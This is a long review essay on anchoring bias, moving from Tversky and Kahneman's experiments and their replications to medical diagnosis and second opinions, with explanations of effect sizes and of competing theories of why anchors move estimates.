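# Anchoring in expert judgement: from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments to medical second opinions

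## What anchoring means for a number and for a diagnosis

Anchoring occurs when a number or an opinion pulls a person's later judgement towards it. Psychologists have studied it since about 1970, mostly by showing people a number and then asking them to estimate something. Doctors also use the word for settling on a diagnosis early and keeping it when later findings suggest a different one, a habit they regard as dangerous. Both meanings are relevant to second opinions, because the professional giving one often already knows what a colleague concluded.

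Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw it stop at 65.

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) tested the medical counterpart in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*. They had 44 hospital doctors individually assess a patient simulator, a mannequin through which an operator speaks. The simulated patient was having a heart attack. He said his family physician had sent him to the emergency department after he phoned about chest pain and breathlessness. Twenty-one doctors heard only that the physician thought it was an emergency, and 20 of them reached the right diagnosis. The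 other 23 heard that the physician thought it was a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Fifteen of them reached the right diagnosis, although they had five minutes instead of four, and six diagnosed pulmonary embolism.

In both cases, something people learned early moved a later answer. The difference is that where a wheel stops has no connection with the membership of the United Nations, while a family physician's opinion usually has a good deal to do with what is wrong with the patient.

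### The terms

An anchor is any number or opinion that a person meets before making a judgement, whether or not it carries information. The anchoring effect is the shift of that judgement towards the anchor. An anchor is uninformative if people know that it has no bearing on the answer, as with the number from the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that replaces a hard task with an easier one. Starting from a known figure and adjusting it is one such heuristic. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, give the example of someone pricing an antique chair inherited from an aunt. A local dealer has a very similar chair in slightly better condition, so the heir starts from the dealer's price and takes a little off. This is sensible, but it goes wrong if the starting price is for a chair signed by its famous designer and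 the heir takes off too little for the missing signature.

A bias is a systematic error, meaning that it runs in the same direction over many judgements, so a single wrong diagnosis cannot establish one. Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics were generally quite useful but sometimes led to biases. Writers on medicine have named more than a hundred biases. In *Clarifying the muddle*, Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) go further than Tversky and Kahneman and argue that whether a medical heuristic is a defect depends on where a doctor uses it. For example, matching a patient to the textbook picture of appendicitis is fast and usually right, and it fails mainly when the disease presents atypically.

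A working diagnosis is the one a clinician holds provisionally while still collecting evidence. UCSF's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on clinical reasoning, describes premature closure as treating the working diagnosis as final too soon and looking no further.

A first opinion is one clinician's judgement of a case, and a second opinion is a later clinician's judgement of the same case. The definition in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* adds that the second doctor should be independent, but in practice this is not always so. According to the review *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology*, Dutch cancer specialists told interviewers that they left minor disagreements with the first doctor out of their reports to protect the relationship. Someone comparing only the two reports could not tell this courtesy from anchoring.

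### A shift between groups, and a diagnosis held too long

Chapman and Johnson point out that the word "anchoring" has covered a procedure (showing people a salient but uninformative number), a result (their answers end up too close to it) and a mental process that might produce the result. Experiments establish the second of these, the result. To measure it, psychologists give one group a high anchor and another a low one, then compare the groups' typical answers. The difference is the anchoring effect. They can't show that the anchor caused any one participant to answer 45, since that person might have said 45 anyway.

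The medical definitions describe anchoring as an individual's failing. PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, defines anchoring bias as a tendency to focus on an initial diagnosis despite later evidence against it. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) describes a typical case. A 44-year-old man had headaches and brain lesions, and after a biopsy his doctors provisionally diagnosed vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. Over the following months, the doctors became certain of the diagnosis and recorded it as certain in the notes, even though repeated scans showed the lesions growing. A second biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour.

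A doctor who anchors in the medical sense has by definition held on to a diagnosis too long, whereas a shift in estimates between two groups may or may not be a mistake. Someone has to decide that the later evidence was strong enough to change the diagnosis, and that person usually knows how the case ended. Newman-Toker warns that such reviews are open to hindsight bias.

The medical term also covers more than one cause. *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) describes a 61-year-old man with burning pain in his left foot. His physician attributed it to nerve damage, and clinicians repeated that explanation at six further visits over two months. The cause was a blocked artery, and his leg was amputated above the knee. Etchells lists five biases that could make clinicians persist with a diagnosis in this way: looking for confirming evidence, overrating information that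 was hard to get, adjusting probabilities too little, staying with the existing plan as alternatives multiply, and being swayed by how the case is presented. Only the third, adjusting probabilities too little, corresponds to the bias Tversky and Kahneman described.

The influence of another doctor's opinion has no settled name. Etchells treats it as framing, citing a randomised trial in which physicians were 10 per cent more likely to list coronary heart disease as their first impression if they had read that another doctor suspected it. UPMC's *Selected Biases* (2023), a teaching handout, reserves "anchoring" for information from early in the diagnostic process and calls the undue influence of earlier clinicians "diagnostic momentum". Radiologists also use the term "alliterative bias", which *Let us talk about mistakes* applies to a reading influenced by a previous report. The review *Cognitive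 biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* gives an example of anchoring in which a surgeon reads the referring physician's label before examining the patient. A search of the medical literature for "anchoring" will therefore miss some of the relevant trials and return many that concern something else.

### Why results do not carry over by themselves

An anchor can pull a numerical estimate part of the way towards it, but nothing lies halfway between a heart attack and a pulmonary embolism, so anchoring in diagnosis has to appear as a change in how many doctors choose each. With numbers, the effect can also depend on whether the anchor and the estimate use the same scale. Chapman and Johnson describe a study in which researchers asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and others whether they would pay $200. When the two groups then estimated what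 the average resident would contribute, their mean answers were $14 and $36. Other residents saw the same dollar anchors but estimated what percentage of people would pay $100. They answered 24 and 29 per cent, which the researchers did not count as an anchoring effect.

An anchor in dollars can have little effect on an answer in percentages, and similarly, an anchor that shifts a doctor's probability estimate may not change the doctor's decision. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found that irrelevant numbers strongly shifted doctors' judgements of probability, but treatment choices did not differ between doctors who saw a low anchor and those who saw a high one.

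A suggested diagnosis also differs from an arbitrary number because it gives the doctor a hypothesis. The doctor may then look for findings that fit it, which is confirmation bias. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, argue that many experiments with written cases cannot separate this from anchoring, since both biases lead the doctor to the suggested diagnosis. They criticise one experiment, in which a patient's own suggestion changed doctors' diagnoses, because its designers had no record of what the doctors suspected beforehand. A better design would add a cue with no medical meaning, such as "you are the 47th patient today". Their criticism of the design is sound, but their distinction between the biases is less secure. Chapman and Johnson allow that even an arbitrary number may work by bringing to mind information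 that fits it, which is close to what Martínez and Martínez call confirmation.

When an anchor is only a number, its effect can also depend on how informative people think it is. Ioannidis (2023) varied how much participants in an online experiment knew about where an anchor came from, and found that its perceived informativeness changed its effect on what they thought goods were worth.

It also matters whose opinion it is. A doctor's own first impression rests on evidence the doctor already has, so treating it as further support counts the same evidence twice. But a colleague's opinion may draw on evidence the doctor lacks, such as an examination a day earlier or ten years of knowing the patient. Trials in which doctors cling to their own first idea therefore give little guidance on how they treat someone else's, or on how they should.

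### Stating the size of an effect

Medical researchers usually report such effects as ratios. The relative risk is the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in another. In the trial by Meyer and colleagues, 8 of the 23 doctors who heard the wrong diagnosis erred, compared with 1 of the 21 who heard none, so the relative risk of error was 7.3. The odds ratio divides the odds instead. The odds here are the number of errors divided by the number of correct answers in each group, which gives an odds ratio of 10.7. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare and differ more when it is common. Meyer and colleagues had first run the experiment on medical students, of whom 38 out of 52 erred after hearing the wrong diagnosis and 4 out of 52 after hearing none. The relative risk was 9.5 and the odds ratio about 33, so a reader who took the odds ratio for a multiple of the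 risk would greatly overestimate the increase in risk.

A confidence interval shows how precisely a study has estimated a figure. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95 per cent of their 95 per cent intervals would contain the true value. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Because the comparison group had only one error, the interval for the doctors' odds ratio is wide, roughly 1.2 to 95 by the usual approximation. Some harm is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The investigators also stopped the trial of doctors at its halfway check, which tends to favour large estimates. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who received suggestions changed their initial diagnosis in 50 per cent of cases, and physicians without them did so in 46.9 per cent. The odds ratio was 1.196, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.80, so those data are compatible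 with no effect.

### When an anchor biases a judgement

Ratios of this kind measure how far people moved. How far they should have moved depends on two quantities, the prior probability and the likelihood ratio. The prior probability of a disease is its probability before a given piece of evidence arrives, and the best guide to it is often how common the disease is among similar patients. Etchells cites a figure of 15 per cent for arterial disease among primary care patients with foot pain. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if the disease is present than if it is absent. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should leave the probability unchanged. The man with the brain tumour felt better on steroids, and his doctors took this as support for vasculitis. But steroids also relieve the symptoms of tumours with swelling around them,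 as Newman-Toker notes, so his improvement was weak evidence for vasculitis, with a ratio not far above 1.

An informative anchor biases a judgement only if it moves the judgement further than its information warrants. A number from a wheel of fortune warrants no movement, so any difference between the groups is an error, and the experimenter can show this without knowing how good the participants are at the task. However, people may assume that an experimenter would not mention a number unless it was relevant. Researchers have ruled out this explanation by using obviously arbitrary anchors. In one case that Chapman and Johnson describe, participants estimated the year of Attila the Hun's defeat after considering a figure built from their own telephone numbers.

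A colleague's opinion warrants some movement towards it, but how much is usually unknown. The right amount depends on how often the colleague is right about such patients and on what the colleague saw. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, makes this argument about an experiment in which people received a computer's predictions after hearing that it was 85 per cent accurate. The experimenters had reversed some of the predictions and called it anchoring bias when people followed the reversed ones. Collins objects that using information can make a particular decision worse without being a bias, and that showing a bias requires a model of how much trust the information deserved.

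The heart attack trial has the same difficulty. Doctors who heard "pulmonary embolism" more often ordered a blood test for clots (12 of 23, against 3 of 18) and more often examined the patient's legs. Both are reasonable after a colleague has suggested a clot. All but two of these doctors either reached the right diagnosis or ordered the full electrocardiogram that would probably have exposed the mistake. The student results show how much the value of a first opinion depends on its accuracy. Of the 52 students who heard the correct diagnosis, 49 were right, one more than among the 52 who heard none. Hearing the wrong diagnosis reduced the number of correct answers by 34. At those rates, the family physician would have to be right about 34 times in 35 before students benefited from hearing his opinion. Nearly all of them could solve this case unaided, however, and a correct opinion could help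 more on a harder one.

Researchers seldom check whether a cue suspected of causing bias was in fact informative. The review *Decision making biases in the allied health professions* found that very few studies of stereotyping had tested whether the stereotype fitted the patients concerned. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) made such a check in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, using records of 108,019 emergency visits by American veterans with heart failure who were short of breath. A triage nurse noted the reason for each visit before the doctor saw the patient, and 4.1 per cent of these notes mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for other differences between the patients, doctors tested 8.8 per cent of those whose notes mentioned it for pulmonary embolism, against 13.4 per cent of the others. Yet almost the same share of each group turned out to have an embolism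 within 30 days, 1.2 and 1.1 per cent respectively. The mention of heart failure therefore seems to have been nearly uninformative about embolism, although doctors tested these patients about a third less often.

This is much better evidence of bias than a count of wrong diagnoses, but it is not conclusive. For patients whose note mentioned heart failure, the confidence interval for the difference in embolism runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so their risk could have been a fifth lower. Ly and colleagues add that the nurses may have known things that aren't in the records, and that patients who told the nurse they thought the problem was their heart may have told the doctor too.

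## Tversky and Kahneman's experiments and how well they replicate

Ly and colleagues could not be sure how much the doctors learned from the nurses' notes. An experimenter can avoid that problem by picking the anchor at random in front of the participants, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their wheel of fortune. Their 1974 article in *Science* is the usual starting point for research on anchoring, although it has only about two pages on the subject and one paragraph on the wheel.

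### The wheel of fortune

Participants estimated several percentages. For each one, the experimenters spun a wheel that stopped at a number between 0 and 100. Participants judged whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then estimated it by moving up or down from the number. The median estimate of the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was 25 among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65.

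The anchoring index expresses a result like this as a share of the distance between the anchors. It is the difference between the median estimates after a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors themselves:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference. An index of 1 means that the estimates were as far apart as the anchors, which would happen if everyone repeated the number on the wheel. Here the typical estimate moved by a little over a third of the distance between the anchors. The index can't show which anchor had the stronger effect. That would take a third group who saw no anchor, and Tversky and Kahneman do not report one.

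Tversky and Kahneman report that payoffs for accuracy did not reduce the effect, but they give no figures. If people stayed near an anchor out of laziness, paying them for accuracy should make them try harder and so weaken the effect. Later evidence is mixed. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), covers 2,601 effect sizes and links incentives to smaller effects. But the preprint of the same work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes a new study of 1,968 people, with a plan registered in advance, in which incentives did not change the effect. The new study is probably the better guide, since the older studies that paid people may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

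Tversky and Kahneman reported few details of the wheel experiment by today's standards. They do not give the number of participants or the spread of their answers, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the 20-point difference. The instructions also told people to start from the number on the wheel. The result therefore shows that people who start from an arbitrary number stay too close to it, but not whether they would start there unprompted.

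### Anchors that people produce themselves

In a second experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Few people can finish the calculation in that time, so Tversky and Kahneman expected the students to multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate. The first four numbers multiply to 1,680 in descending order but only 24 in ascending order. If people then adjust too little, both groups should guess too low, and the ascending group should guess lower. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The true product is 40,320, about 18 times the first median and 79 times the second.

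These students generated their own anchor by starting a calculation that they had no time to finish. Unlike a number from a wheel, a partial product is informative, because the full product must be at least as large. Starting from it is sensible, and the mistake is to stop adjusting too soon. A doctor's own first impression of a patient is also a self-generated anchor. Such anchors are harder to study because the experimenter cannot see them. Tversky and Kahneman did not know how far each student had got, so they could not measure the distance between anchors, which is needed to calculate an anchoring index.

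They also used anchoring to explain errors about compound events, which are events made up of several simpler ones. Their evidence came from a study in which Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose which of two events to bet on. One event was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, putting the marble back each time. The probability of this is 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times:

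0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

Most people preferred Bar-Hillel's bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red to a single draw with a probability of 0.5, although the chance of seven reds is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. Bar-Hillel also offered a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 per cent red. The chance of missing every time is again 0.9⁷, so the chance of at least one red marble is about 0.52. Most people preferred the single draw to this bet, and so chose the less likely event again.

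Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from the probability of one draw, 0.9 or 0.1, and adjust it too little. They thought this would make planners too optimistic, since a project with many steps succeeds only if every step does. They thought it would also make people underestimate the risk of failure in a nuclear reactor or a human body, which can fail when one essential part breaks down. This explanation fits the bets, but it is an interpretation. Bar-Hillel's participants chose between gambles instead of giving estimates, and they did not see different anchors for the same gamble, so the wheel experiment is better evidence of anchoring.

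Tversky and Kahneman extended the idea to confidence ranges. Researchers had asked people for a low value that the true answer had only a 1 per cent chance of falling below, and a high value that it had only a 1 per cent chance of exceeding. If people judged these limits well, the truth would fall outside them for 2 per cent of questions. In most of the studies, it fell outside them for about 30 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from their best estimate and adjust too little in both directions.

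They tested this by changing the question. For each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, one group named a value that they thought had a 10 per cent chance of being too high, or of being too low. A second group received the median values from the first and judged the odds that the true figure was higher or lower. If the wording made no difference, the second group should have answered nine to one, but their median answer was three to one. Tversky and Kahneman reasoned that people in the second group had started from the value in the question, or from even odds, rather than from their own best estimate.

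The two groups also erred in opposite directions when Tversky and Kahneman compared their answers with the true values. Events to which the first group gave a probability of 10 per cent happened 24 per cent of the time, so that group was overconfident. The second group was underconfident, giving an average probability of 34 per cent to events that happened 26 per cent of the time. This supports anchoring better than the marbles do, because changing the likely starting point reversed the error. Still, nobody observed people's starting points, and Tversky and Kahneman attribute the narrow ranges only partly to anchoring.

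### The earlier work and the claim about experts

The idea of insufficient adjustment predates Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, which cites a 1971 review by Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, for the statement that people typically adjust too little. Slovic and Lichtenstein had also used the idea to explain how people value gambles. Someone who has to price a gamble in dollars tends to start from the prize, which is already in dollars, and then takes off too little for the chance of not winning it. The wheel experiment went further because the wheel's number had nothing to do with the answer, whereas a prize does affect what a gamble is worth.

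By 1983, more than 420 publications had cited the *Science* article (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983, *This Week's Citation Classic*). Part of its appeal was the claim that experienced researchers are prone to the same biases as lay people when they think intuitively. Tversky and Kahneman based this on their own studies of people with statistical training. Research psychologists had put too much faith in small samples, and others had neglected how common an outcome was when they predicted it from a description. Tversky and Kahneman added that people with this training avoid elementary mistakes but make similar ones in harder problems.

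These findings concern a different heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman call representativeness. People who use it judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Tversky and Kahneman's only remark about sophistication and anchoring is that both "naive" and "sophisticated" people give confidence ranges that are too narrow. None of the work they describe involved professionals who saw an anchor and then estimated something in their own field. Other psychologists ran experiments of this kind later. The 1974 article contains hardly any evidence on whether experts anchor too, though it is often cited for the view that they do.

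### Replication with general samples

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), better known as Many Labs, is the best test of whether the basic effect is real. The project repeated tests of 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them in the United States and 11 elsewhere. For anchoring, it used four of the 15 questions in a 1995 study by Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman. Participants received a number that was clearly too low or too high and then made an estimate.

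Klein and colleagues report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary within a group. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.8 large.

| Quantity estimated | Cohen's *d* | 99 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the United States | 2.42 | 2.33 to 2.51 |
| Height of Mount Everest | 2.23 | 2.14 to 2.32 |
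| Population of Chicago | 1.79 | 1.71 to 1.87 |
| Distance from San Francisco to New York | 1.17 | 1.09 to 1.25 |

These are very large effects. If the answers in each group followed a bell curve, a random person from the high-anchor group would give a higher estimate than a random person from the low-anchor group about 80 per cent of the time with a *d* of 1.17, and about 96 per cent of the time with a *d* of 2.42. The real answers were more erratic than a bell curve, so these percentages are only a rough guide. But all four questions produced a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in all 36 samples, and it made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory.

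The project could detect effects that don't replicate. Earlier researchers had found that a glimpse of the American flag made people more conservative, and that a faint picture of banknotes made them more supportive of the existing social system. When Klein and colleagues repeated these experiments, both effects were close to zero.

The original anchoring study had a *d* of 0.93, and Klein and colleagues conclude that it underestimated the effect. The comparison is loose because 0.93 is an average over all 15 questions in a study with a different design. Klein and colleagues also didn't ask people whether the answer was higher or lower than the anchor, and they used no wheel. A participant who receives a number without explanation may take it for a hint. Many Labs therefore leaves little doubt that badly wrong numbers pull people's estimates towards them, but it did not test numbers that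 people know to be random.

*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) brings together individual answers from existing experiments. It contains 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people on 412 questions, from 96 studies. Such collections may exaggerate an effect, because studies that find nothing often stay unpublished. Röseler and colleagues also asked contributors for their unpublished studies and found no difference in effect size between those and the published ones. This is reassuring, although researchers who share their data may not be typical of the field.

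*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* covers more of the literature and did find extensive publication bias. The average effect was a Hedges' *g* (almost the same as Cohen's *d*) of 0.825, and it remained large after correction for the bias. However, the results varied greatly, and about 94 per cent of that variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular anchor on a particular task.

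Some of those differences matter for professionals. The meta-analysis links random numbers to weaker effects or none, which makes the wheel of fortune a rather untypical example of anchoring. Part of the usual effect may come from people treating the anchor as information. The preprint also reports smaller effects among people who knew more about what they were estimating, both in the pooled studies and in the new one. Klein and colleagues similarly suspected that their samples differed because some people had a better idea of the height of Everest or the population of Chicago. If knowledge protects people, results from students who are guessing should overstate the effect on experts. But knowing a fact is different from having experience with uncertain cases, and a doctor facing a puzzling patient may also be guessing.

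Anchoring is also less dependable when people state a preference. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) contrasts the robust results of the classic estimation tasks with inconsistent results for how much people are willing to pay. Diagnosis is closer to estimation, since whether a patient has the disease is a matter of fact.

### Numbers that people merely see

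Some psychologists have made the bolder claim that a number can act as an anchor even if nobody asks people to think about it. Such a number is called an incidental anchor. In the best-known example, people were willing to pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17.

Replications have not supported the claim that incidental anchors influence people's estimates. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, ran three studies and found no statistically significant effect of incidental anchors, although the standard anchoring procedure still produced robust effects. They concluded that anchoring may occur only when people have to think explicitly about the anchor. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, tested whether an incidental number would change estimates of sales. FORRT's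 *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that they found a *d* of 0.04 (95 per cent interval −0.01 to 0.09), compared with 0.30 in the original study. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a review on the Replication Index blog, extends the criticism to subliminal anchors, which appear too briefly for people to notice. It finds signs of publication bias and concludes that the true effects are very small or zero.

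These failures do little to weaken the case that a first opinion can influence a second, because a doctor who reads a colleague's diagnosis in a referral letter is thinking about it explicitly. But the failures are a problem for the experiment that Martínez and Martínez propose, which uses the cue "you are the 47th patient today". Unless the doctors had to compare that number with something, it would be an incidental anchor and would probably have no effect. Such a result would not show that doctors are immune to anchoring on a diagnosis.

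### Whether some people are more prone to anchoring

Anchors dependably move groups of people, but it is less clear which people they move most. Psychologists have looked for links between susceptibility to anchoring and intelligence, narcissism and other traits, with contradictory results. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, suspected that the measurements were at fault.

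Researchers commonly score a person's susceptibility to anchoring by dividing the distance from the anchor to the person's estimate by the distance from the anchor to the true value. Suppose the true value is 5 and the anchor is 6. Someone who answers 5.1 scores 0.9, while someone who answers 5.6 scores 0.4 and appears more strongly anchored. If susceptibility is a stable trait, the second person should also stay closer to the anchor on other questions.

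People's anchoring scores are only weakly consistent from one question to another. Röseler and colleagues analysed 41 studies, with 9,825 participants, in which each person answered several questions. The average correlation between people's scores on any two questions was about 0.13, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The typical study had six questions, which by the standard formula gives a total score with a reliability of about 0.46. Researchers usually want 0.7, which would take about 16 questions.

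Adding questions helps only if the score measures susceptibility to anchoring. In the few studies where scores were consistent, they mostly reflected how large a person's estimates were in general. For example, if every anchor in a test is too high, people who habitually guess high will look susceptible because their estimates are close to the anchors, even if they ignored them. The highest correlation, 0.93, came from a study in which people priced three hotels at once after seeing the same anchor, so it shows little about how they would respond to a different task.

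Anchoring can have a strong effect on groups even when scores of individual susceptibility are unreliable. If a high anchor raised everyone's estimate by about the same amount, the groups would differ greatly, but there would be no stable differences between people to measure. Susceptibility might also change from moment to moment, or other influences on people's estimates might obscure it. Röseler and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right.

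Current measures give no good basis for calling one person more prone to anchoring than another. A reported link with a personality trait may result only from the particular questions used, and failing to find a link means little when the measures are this noisy. A hospital could not use them to pick the doctors who are best at giving second opinions. However, Röseler and colleagues had no data from experts, so doctors may still differ consistently in how prone they are to anchoring when they judge cases in their own field.

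People do differ consistently in a related task, in which they make an estimate, receive someone else's, and then revise their own. Some reliably move further towards the advice than others. Röseler and colleagues excluded studies of this task because the participant's own estimate and the advice can both act as anchors. Someone who barely moves may be little influenced by the adviser's number or strongly anchored on their own. The task resembles a second opinion more closely than the wheel of fortune experiment does, so doctors may differ in how much they defer to a colleague even if they do not differ in their general susceptibility to anchors.

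## Why an anchor moves an estimate

Psychologists agree that anchors move people's estimates, but they disagree about why. The reason matters for second opinions, because some explanations would apply to any earlier opinion and others only to numbers. Much of the research concerns four explanations. People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, as Tversky and Kahneman proposed (insufficient adjustment). The anchor may bring to mind facts that agree with it (selective accessibility), or it may change how people use the answer scale (scale distortion). People may also take the anchor as a hint.

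### Insufficient adjustment

Tversky and Kahneman did not explain what makes people stop adjusting. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich proposed an answer in 2001, which *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes as a loop. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, they move some distance away and check again, until they reach a value that seems plausible. Usually a range of values seems plausible, and the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. Someone who thinks a river could be anywhere from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres long would therefore answer about 1,000 after starting from 200, and about 2,000 after starting from 5,000.

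This account has trouble explaining the effect of anchors that are already plausible. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) pointed out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* that such anchors also influence people, even though someone who starts inside the plausible range has no edge to move to. *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli* reports that other researchers had looked for adjustment from numbers that an experimenter supplied and failed to find it.

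For some years, psychologists avoided the problem by applying the adjustment account only to anchors that people produce themselves. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka, for example, may start from 0°C, where water freezes, and adjust downward because they know that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. Psychologists used selective accessibility to explain the effect of numbers supplied by an experimenter. They have since dropped this division, and Röseler and colleagues treat adjustment as a possible explanation for both kinds of anchor.

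Checking an estimate and moving it away from the anchor take effort, so people with little attention to spare should stop sooner and stay closer to the anchor. The evidence on this conflicts. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* describes an earlier experiment in which mentally depleted people adjusted less, but its own test, on people who had just woken in the night, found no increase in anchoring. In 2022, Röseler and other colleagues tried to repeat Epley and Gilovich's work and found that neither a distracting task nor a warning about anchoring made any difference. But by far the largest of these tests, reported in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, found that distraction increased anchoring. That paper appears to be a fuller account of the 1,968-person experiment in the preprint *50 Years of Anchoring*.

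Falk Lieder and colleagues argued in 2018 that stopping early can be rational. Each further step of adjustment tends to improve an estimate by less than the step before, but it takes just as much time. If *E*(*n*) is the cost of the error that remains after *n* steps, and each step costs *c*, the best number of steps is the one that minimises

*E*(*n*) + *cn*

Suppose that the anchor is 20 units from the truth, each unit of error carries a penalty of one point, and each step halves the remaining error but adds a penalty of two points. The total penalty is 20 points with no adjustment, 12 after one step, 9 after two, 8.5 after three and 9.25 after four. It is best to stop after three steps, when the estimate is still 2.5 units short of the truth. If each step added four points, it would be best to stop after two, 5 units short. The real model is more complicated, since people take random steps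 and tend to keep those that lead to more plausible values, but it involves the same trade-off.

If Lieder and colleagues are right, an anchored estimate can be biased even though the person made good use of limited time. Their model predicts more anchoring when people have more to lose by taking longer, and they found this in an experiment. Röseler and colleagues object that the task differed so much from usual anchoring tasks that the result may not be anchoring.

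### Adjusting in a hurry

Röseler and colleagues tested a clear prediction of the adjustment account, that people with less time should stay closer to the anchor. One earlier study had found stronger anchoring under time pressure when people judged the feelings of characters in stories, but another had found no difference when consumers judged prices. Neither study's plan was registered in advance. Röseler and colleagues ran four studies with registered plans and 898 participants in total.

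| Task | People | Time allowed | Did anchors attract estimates? | Did less time strengthen this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths of rivers | 180 | Two minutes for 30 rivers, or no limit | Yes | No |
| Distances between cities, marked on a line | 290 | 4 to 22 seconds each | No, they mostly repelled them | No |
| Number of letter b's in a grid, from two options | 60 | 1 second each, or no limit | No | No |
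| General-knowledge questions | 368 | 7 seconds each, or no limit | Yes | No |

Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies in calling this a falsification. In two of the studies, the anchors did not draw people's estimates towards them, so time pressure had no anchoring effect to strengthen. In the study of cities, raising the anchor by 100 kilometres even lowered the average estimate by about 56 kilometres.

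The time limit in the river study apparently did little to reduce the time people spent on each estimate. Most of the hurried group got through only 12 to 17 rivers in their two minutes, or roughly 7 to 10 seconds per river. The others nearly always answered for all 30 rivers and took a median of 266 seconds, or about 9 seconds per river.

The general-knowledge study is the best of the four. Hurried participants took an average of 4.2 seconds per answer and the others 9.9 seconds, yet the anchors affected both groups about equally. Its main weakness is that Röseler and colleagues left out 52 people who missed the seven-second limit, so the hurried group lost many of its slowest members. The experimenters supplied the anchors in all four studies, so the results are weak evidence about anchors that people produce themselves, such as a doctor's own first impression.

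There is some more direct evidence that people adjust in steps. Röseler and colleagues cite a price negotiation study in which people reported each step and moved steadily away from the anchor by smaller and smaller amounts. However, asking people to report their steps may make them take steps they would otherwise skip.

Röseler and colleagues want to keep the idea that people adjust away from an anchor, but add that they can also move back towards it. This would fit their results but weaken the prediction they set out to test, because someone who can move in either direction might be closer to the anchor or further from it when time runs out.

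### Selective accessibility

Before making an estimate, people are usually asked whether the answer is higher or lower than the anchor. Strack and Mussweiler's explanation is that people answer this question by considering whether the true value might equal the anchor and looking for facts that would fit. Those facts then come to mind more easily when they make their own estimate. For example, someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles may picture the whole country from north to south, while someone given an anchor of 200 miles need only think of Louisiana. So two people with the same knowledge of geography may use different parts of it to estimate the river's length.

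If this is right, an anchor should matter much less when the facts it brings to mind have no bearing on the estimate. Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 32 students. Some compared the height of the Brandenburg Gate with 150 metres and others with 25 metres, after reading that the experimenters had picked the values at random. They then estimated either its height or its width. Others answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. The high anchor raised estimates by 1.75 standard deviations compared with the low one when both questions concerned the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed.

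The result shows that having a number in mind is not enough. It is weaker evidence for selective accessibility in particular, because other explanations could also account for it. A building's height is a poor hint about its width and an odd place to start adjusting from. With about eight people in each condition, the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

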